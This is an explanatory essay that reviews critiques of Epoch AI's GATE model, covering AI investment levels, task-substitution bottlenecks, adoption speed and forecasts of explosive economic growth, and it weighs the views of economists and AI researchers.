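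Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction from GATE, starting with what companies are spending and asking what they would have to believe for it to make sense. If the last dollar invested just pays for itself, the spending projected through 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its previous level. With no further jump, this adds a total of about 5 percentage points to US output growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, and with these jumps the total could reach 58 points. On this account, companies are preparing for a large gain and possibly a transformation of the economy, but they are far from certain of it. The method can't show whether the companies are right, because it assumes that they invest sensibly.

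Potlogea and Ho's own doubts about the growth forecast also weaken the case that the world is underinvesting in AI. The planner invests so heavily in 2025 because it foresees rapid growth soon afterward. Anyone who rejects the prediction of 23% growth in 2027 should therefore also distrust the $25 trillion figure.

### Benefits to society and profits for investors

GATE's planner adds up the gains to everyone, whereas a company has to recover its costs from what customers pay it. Suppose a $1 trillion project would bring full automation forward by a month. With the wage bill at $50 trillion a year, the extra month of work would be worth about $4.2 trillion, before running costs and discounting. If the company could collect a tenth of this, it would take in about $420 billion and lose $580 billion on the project. A sensible investor would therefore refuse a project that the planner would approve.

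The research wedge is supposed to represent this problem. The technical paper introduces it to reduce the "substantial upward bias" that the model's results could have if the planner counts all the benefits of research. Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge barely affected spending in 2025, so they inferred that benefits to others did not fully explain the gap.

But the wedge is a weak test of that explanation. It lowers the expected returns to hardware and software research but not the returns to buying chips. Even a setting of 10 reduces what the planner expects another dollar of software research to achieve by only about 28%, while a company that could keep a tenth of the benefits would see its return fall by 90%.

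Leaving out chips matters because companies use many of them for training, and training resembles research. Once a company shows that a system can do a job, rivals can study its methods and build something similar, and competition passes much of the value to customers. A company that spends a trillion dollars on training may therefore bring full automation closer for everyone while keeping little of the benefit. GATE's planner counts all of that benefit whether or not the wedge is on.

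GATE can't show how much of the spending would be profitable, because it doesn't calculate prices, wages or interest rates, but AI developers' revenues give some idea. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that the largest developers' revenues have been growing two- to threefold a year, and that this trend would bring them to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. That might support roughly the current level of spending, but it would cover only a small part of $25 trillion a year.

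For the same reason, evidence that society should invest more doesn't rule out a bubble. Wachter and Wachter warn that the largest investors risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow in line with their spending, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) describes the possible outcome as "history's largest capital misallocation." By Wachter and Wachter's measure, AI investment in 2026 will far exceed the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, which was about 1.5% of US output. Many companies that laid fiber-optic cable during that boom went bankrupt, but the public went on using the cable. AI investors could likewise lose money even if society would benefit from more investment.

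### Could competition lead to too much investment?

The planner's choices match a market's only under the conditions Golub sets out in his review for Epoch AI, and real markets don't meet them. People can't insure against every future outcome, such as AI progress stalling, and markets for intellectual property don't pay companies for all the benefits their research brings to others. Large AI companies may also have enough market power to limit supply and keep prices high, in which case fewer digital workers would enter the economy than GATE predicts.

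These departures from the ideal don't all reduce investment. Golub notes that in markets where the winner takes most of the profits, companies may overinvest at first to strengthen their claim to a future monopoly. Suppose two companies each spend $500 billion to be first with the same system, and the winner will earn $1.2 trillion. If each has an even chance of winning, each has an expected profit of $100 billion. But if either could have built the system alone just as quickly, the second $500 billion adds nothing for society. A race like this could push private spending above the planner's level even though companies don't collect all the benefits of their work.

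Golub recommends adding taxes and subsidies on investment to GATE, so that users could see how such distortions change its results. He calls this the "lowest-hanging fruit" for further research. A version that taxed or subsidized investment in chips as well as research would be a much better test of whether private returns explain the gap.

He also questions whether companies do too little AI research. AI could contribute to political instability or a loss of control over weapons and biological hazards, and the companies developing it would not bear most of the harm. If the harm is large enough, slowing development could be good for society even when faster development would be profitable. GATE leaves these harms out. Its planner's objective depends only on consumption, so the recommended investment for 2025 would be the same however dangerous AI was.

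## Do the growth assumptions behind the model hold up?

The optimal investment in GATE is so large because the model forecasts extreme growth. Under the default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all tasks, and growth becomes explosive somewhere between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho were surprised by such large effects so far from full automation. They then turned on all three add-ons at once, so the planner undervalued research, doubted how far automation would go, and could not move displaced workers to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as in the best years of East Asia's catch-up in the twentieth century, and it still became explosive around full automation.

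The timing is harder to defend, and Potlogea and Ho themselves doubt the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the online model would accept, it still projected 10% growth in world output in 2030. He thought a model like this should at least allow for the possibility that growth never takes off. Both economists valued GATE because it makes technologists' assumptions clear enough for economists to argue with, but Benzell called it a bad tool for prediction.

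Potlogea and Ho say they built the model for qualitative lessons. The main one is that growth could speed up greatly long before AI can do everything, even if the remaining tasks limit output.

### How much do the remaining tasks hold back output?

Suppose AI makes 30% of tasks practically free while capital stays the same. Under GATE's formula for combining tasks, effective labor rises by a factor of 0.7^(1/ρ) if the displaced workers stay idle, and by a factor of 0.7^((1−ρ)/ρ) if they move to the other tasks. Output rises by less because labor's exponent in the production function is 0.65.

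| | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| Effective labor, ρ = −0.65 (default) | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Output, ρ = −0.65 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Effective labor, ρ = −5 (the lowest setting) | 1.07 times | 1.5 times |
| Output, ρ = −5 | 1.05 times | 1.3 times |

These are one-time gains, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. If output rises 1.8-fold, it grows by 22% a year over three years but only 4% a year over 15. With ρ at −5 and workers free to move, the rates are about 10% and 2%. In this example, spreading the gains over 15 years instead of three reduces growth more than choosing the strongest bottlenecks GATE allows.

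Economists who expect modest growth often assume strong bottlenecks. The economist Jones calculated for illustration that AI could replace all mental work, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and still raise GDP by only 19% (Conversable Economist, 2026). The idle-worker formula gives the same 19% when ρ is −4, but with GATE's default of −0.65, output would almost triple.

Benzell and Fradkin doubt that a single value of ρ, which sets how easily tasks substitute for one another, can describe the whole economy. GATE treats every pair of tasks as equally substitutable. Benzell suspects that most pairs are fairly good substitutes, but that a minority are strong complements and would hold the economy back. He therefore advises users to choose a value of ρ further below zero.

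In his review for Epoch AI, Golub objects to a constant ρ for a different reason. An AI system that does routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a better system might supervise or replace that professional. He considers letting ρ vary one of the most important changes Epoch AI could make to the model. He adds that new tasks could appear, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. If only people could do them, the human share of work would shrink more slowly than it does in GATE, which would preserve jobs but could also keep bottlenecks in place.

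Past automation offers a real-world test of these assumptions. In spring 2023, before Erdil and Besiroglu's paper came out, economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debated in *The Great Inflection?* why machines had taken over so much work without speeding up growth. Clancy described a model in which inventors must complete many tasks to develop each new technology. Suppose that every year each task takes 1% more work because ideas get harder to find, while automation frees 1% of workers for the remaining tasks. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2% a year. It speeds up only if automation accelerates or becomes complete.

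Besiroglu agreed with that condition and expected AI to meet it. Earlier machines each did a small part of a job, and firms had to redesign their work around them, whereas AI with all of a person's abilities could take over many tasks at once. He argued that even if AI could do only 75% of tasks, having ten times as many digital workers might be worth as much as doubling all human labor. He gave a 65% chance that growth would run at ten times its past rate for at least a decade, assuming AI could do most or all human tasks. Clancy gave it a 10% to 20% chance. Another growth economist, Vollrath (2023), answered "No" in *Economic Growth Blog* to whether AI would cause explosive growth.

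### How quickly would the economy adopt AI?

In GATE, AI can start doing a task as soon as it is capable of it and has enough computing power. Firms don't need to reorganize, and nobody has to build robots. The technical paper, *GATE*, explains that modeling physical work separately would take a lot of computation and be highly speculative, because there are no good measurements of what that work is worth or what robots would need.

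Benzell and Fradkin consider this a serious omission. Full automation would require replacing much of the world's existing equipment, and Fradkin points out that the world has not finished switching to electric cars. Benzell also tried to imagine how output could grow by 20% in 2027. If about a quarter of work can be done remotely, AI would have to take over essentially all of it within two years, because new robots and the returns from reinvestment could not contribute much by then.

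In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) agree with AI developers that capabilities are already exploding, and accept that standard growth theory allows output to explode too. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they call the uncertainty enormous.

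They advise people to consider how rich society will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and 100 times as large after 30. Forecasts of double-digit growth therefore imply that society will become far richer.

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth. GATE includes some of them and leaves out others.

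| What double-digit growth requires | How GATE treats it |
|---|---|
| Fast automation across the whole economy | AI can start each task as soon as it is capable and has the computing power |
| Continued high spending on what AI produces, rather than on things that need people or scarce materials | ρ covers part of this, but land and similar inputs have no effect by default |
| Buyers for the extra output, and firms that invest to produce it | The planner consumes or invests everything the economy produces |
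| No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value | Not included |
| Explosive technological progress because AI automates research | Only chips and AI software improve |

GATE suggests that the last assumption isn't strictly necessary, because its economy grows by 23% a year even though technology outside AI doesn't improve. But it offers no evidence for the first or third, which are built into the model. Benzell is especially critical of how the model treats saving. As AI replaces workers, income moves to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. If they save less, the economy has less to reinvest. About a year before GATE came out, he suggested to Besiroglu that users should be able to set the saving rate themselves.

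Moll has also bet on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho (not Anson Ho, who wrote about GATE with Potlogea) bet that US output per person will not rise 15% above its previous peak within a year at any time through 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that it will. Moll's side would pay $240,000 if it lost and receive $60,000 if it won. These odds suggest only that Moll's side puts the chance of such growth below 20% and the other side puts it above 20%.

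In reply to the objection that automation will be slow, Erdil and Besiroglu say they consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible delay between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation. They add that automating the last tasks raises growth the most. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks every year and each becomes practically free. With ρ at −0.65 and workers free to switch tasks, their formula gives output growth of 2.6% in the first year and 31% in the year when the share left to people falls from 10% to 9%.

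At that pace, growth would take about 90 years to become explosive. Moll and Imas say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100, so their argument and Erdil and Besiroglu's could both be right. But GATE's default forecast for 2027 contradicts Moll and Imas, and it depends on the fast adoption they doubt.

### How much work will AI affect in ten years?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects even less growth. According to Potlogea and Ho, he forecasts that AI will add less than 2% in total to US GDP over ten years. He multiplies the share of economic activity that AI will affect by the average cost savings on that activity. He assumes that AI will affect about 5% of activity and cut its cost by about 15%, which would raise productivity by about 0.75% over the decade. The extra investment that follows might bring the gain in output to a little over 1%.

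The same multiplication can give a much larger answer. Labor accounts for 65% of output in GATE, so making 30% of labor tasks free would save 19.5% of all costs and raise output by about 20%. GATE's own formula gives 40% to 80%, because the multiplication is a good approximation only for small changes. But most of the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and GATE's comes from their assumptions about how much work AI will affect and how much cheaper it will make that work.

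In a Kent Clark Center survey of economists, Acemoglu wrote that applications able to raise productivity substantially didn't exist yet, and that complex organizations would need time to adopt them once they did. The argument had shifted by 2026, when Moll and Imas had few doubts about what AI would be able to do but shared Acemoglu's doubts about how quickly organizations would use it.

Epoch AI's researchers answer that AI's present share of work is a poor guide to its future share. Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that extrapolating from the small part of the economy AI has automated would suggest a transition lasting centuries. He preferred to ask how many core abilities AI still lacks and how many it gained over the previous 10 to 15 years. Potlogea and Ho say they extended a standard economic model, set its parameters using the available evidence and expert opinion, and found large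 accelerations in growth more often than not. They therefore find confident skepticism very difficult to justify.

Their simulations are a weaker reply to Acemoglu than this suggests. The computing power needed to automate each further task is an assumption in GATE, so the model can show what would follow if AI became able to do 30% of the world's work within a few years, but not whether that will happen.

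### Regulation, resources and other objections

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen even if AI could do most or all human tasks. They judged how likely each one was to prevent that growth.

| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The economic and military incentives to use it are very strong | Unlikely |
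| Land, energy or capital runs short | Land and energy leave room for about 100 times as much output | Unlikely |
| Automation is slow | A delay of 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible one, and the last tasks add the most | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work alone | People would probably have to keep a quarter of all tasks for this to matter enough | Unlikely |
| Research proves harder than expected | A larger workforce could be enough | Very unlikely |
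| Official statistics miss the growth | GDP estimates in rich countries have not been systematically too low | Unlikely |
| People prefer human service | Output could rise eightfold even if people kept a quarter of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | None could replace human labor in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits growth | Energy alone would allow at least 1,000 times as much output | Very unlikely |

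On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu point to England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled both out until the government gave up. The example shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about whether a government can limit the technology's use at home, since England wanted its own factories to use the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu expect rules on AI to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear energy. Even rules that eventually fail could delay growth by years, which would matter a great deal to a forecast for 2027.

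Resources could also run short. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in a Foundation for American Innovation essay on the limits to explosive growth, argues that the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times as much in the way it does now. But Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, so land would allow output to grow by a factor of somewhat under 100 even if nobody used it more efficiently. Sunlight could supply about 1,000 times as much energy as people use. At 30% a year, output would grow 100-fold in less than 18 years, so growth could be explosive for a while before these limits stopped it.

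They are less sure about other bottlenecks. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since early farming societies, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared along the way. A simple statistical rule based on this history gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower that estimate because a growing AI workforce could still produce a temporary burst of growth. Factories and other equipment would have to expand unusually quickly, but China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in a single year.

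Even if each objection is unlikely to hold, the chance that at least one does can be large. Suppose each of the five "unlikely" objections has a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, and each of the four "very unlikely" ones has a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance that none of them prevents it is about 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent, because AI that is good enough at solving problems to get around one bottleneck can probably get around others too. This makes it more likely that all the objections fail, and helps explain why the two researchers put the overall odds at about even.

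### Is GATE too cautious?

Some AI researchers think GATE underestimates growth. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent about three hours reviewing the paper. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he writes that some of its assumptions are "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance." He expects AI to become faster and more capable than human researchers, which could speed up software research and the construction of chip factories. When he ran GATE's 95th-percentile scenario, the results were much less aggressive than his own median forecast. He thought that probably no settings could make up for the difference.

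In GATE, better AI doesn't make each dollar spent on software research more productive. To make software ten times as efficient within a year, the planner would have to spend about 5,000 times the initial $5 billion, or roughly $25 trillion, even if ideas didn't get harder to find. Greenblatt and others think millions of AI researchers could achieve such progress without the whole economy growing first. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE can't produce this kind of "software intelligence explosion" unless the economy also grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

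GATE also assumes constant total factor productivity, which lowers its forecasts. Fradkin gives the example of a factory that uses AI to decide when to turn its heating and cooling on and off. The factory becomes more efficient with the same building and equipment, a kind of gain GATE leaves out. The technical paper, *GATE*, says this omission might make its estimates too conservative. At the recent US pace, ordinary productivity growth would add only about one percentage point to annual growth, so the omission matters most if AI speeds up research in general.

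Potlogea and Ho take the criticism from both sides as a reason to give the results some weight. But the two kinds of error may not cancel out, because they affect different periods. A lack of robots and slow adoption would reduce growth mostly in the first years of the transition, while superhuman AI and faster research would raise it mostly later. GATE could therefore be far too optimistic about the 2020s and too cautious about later decades.
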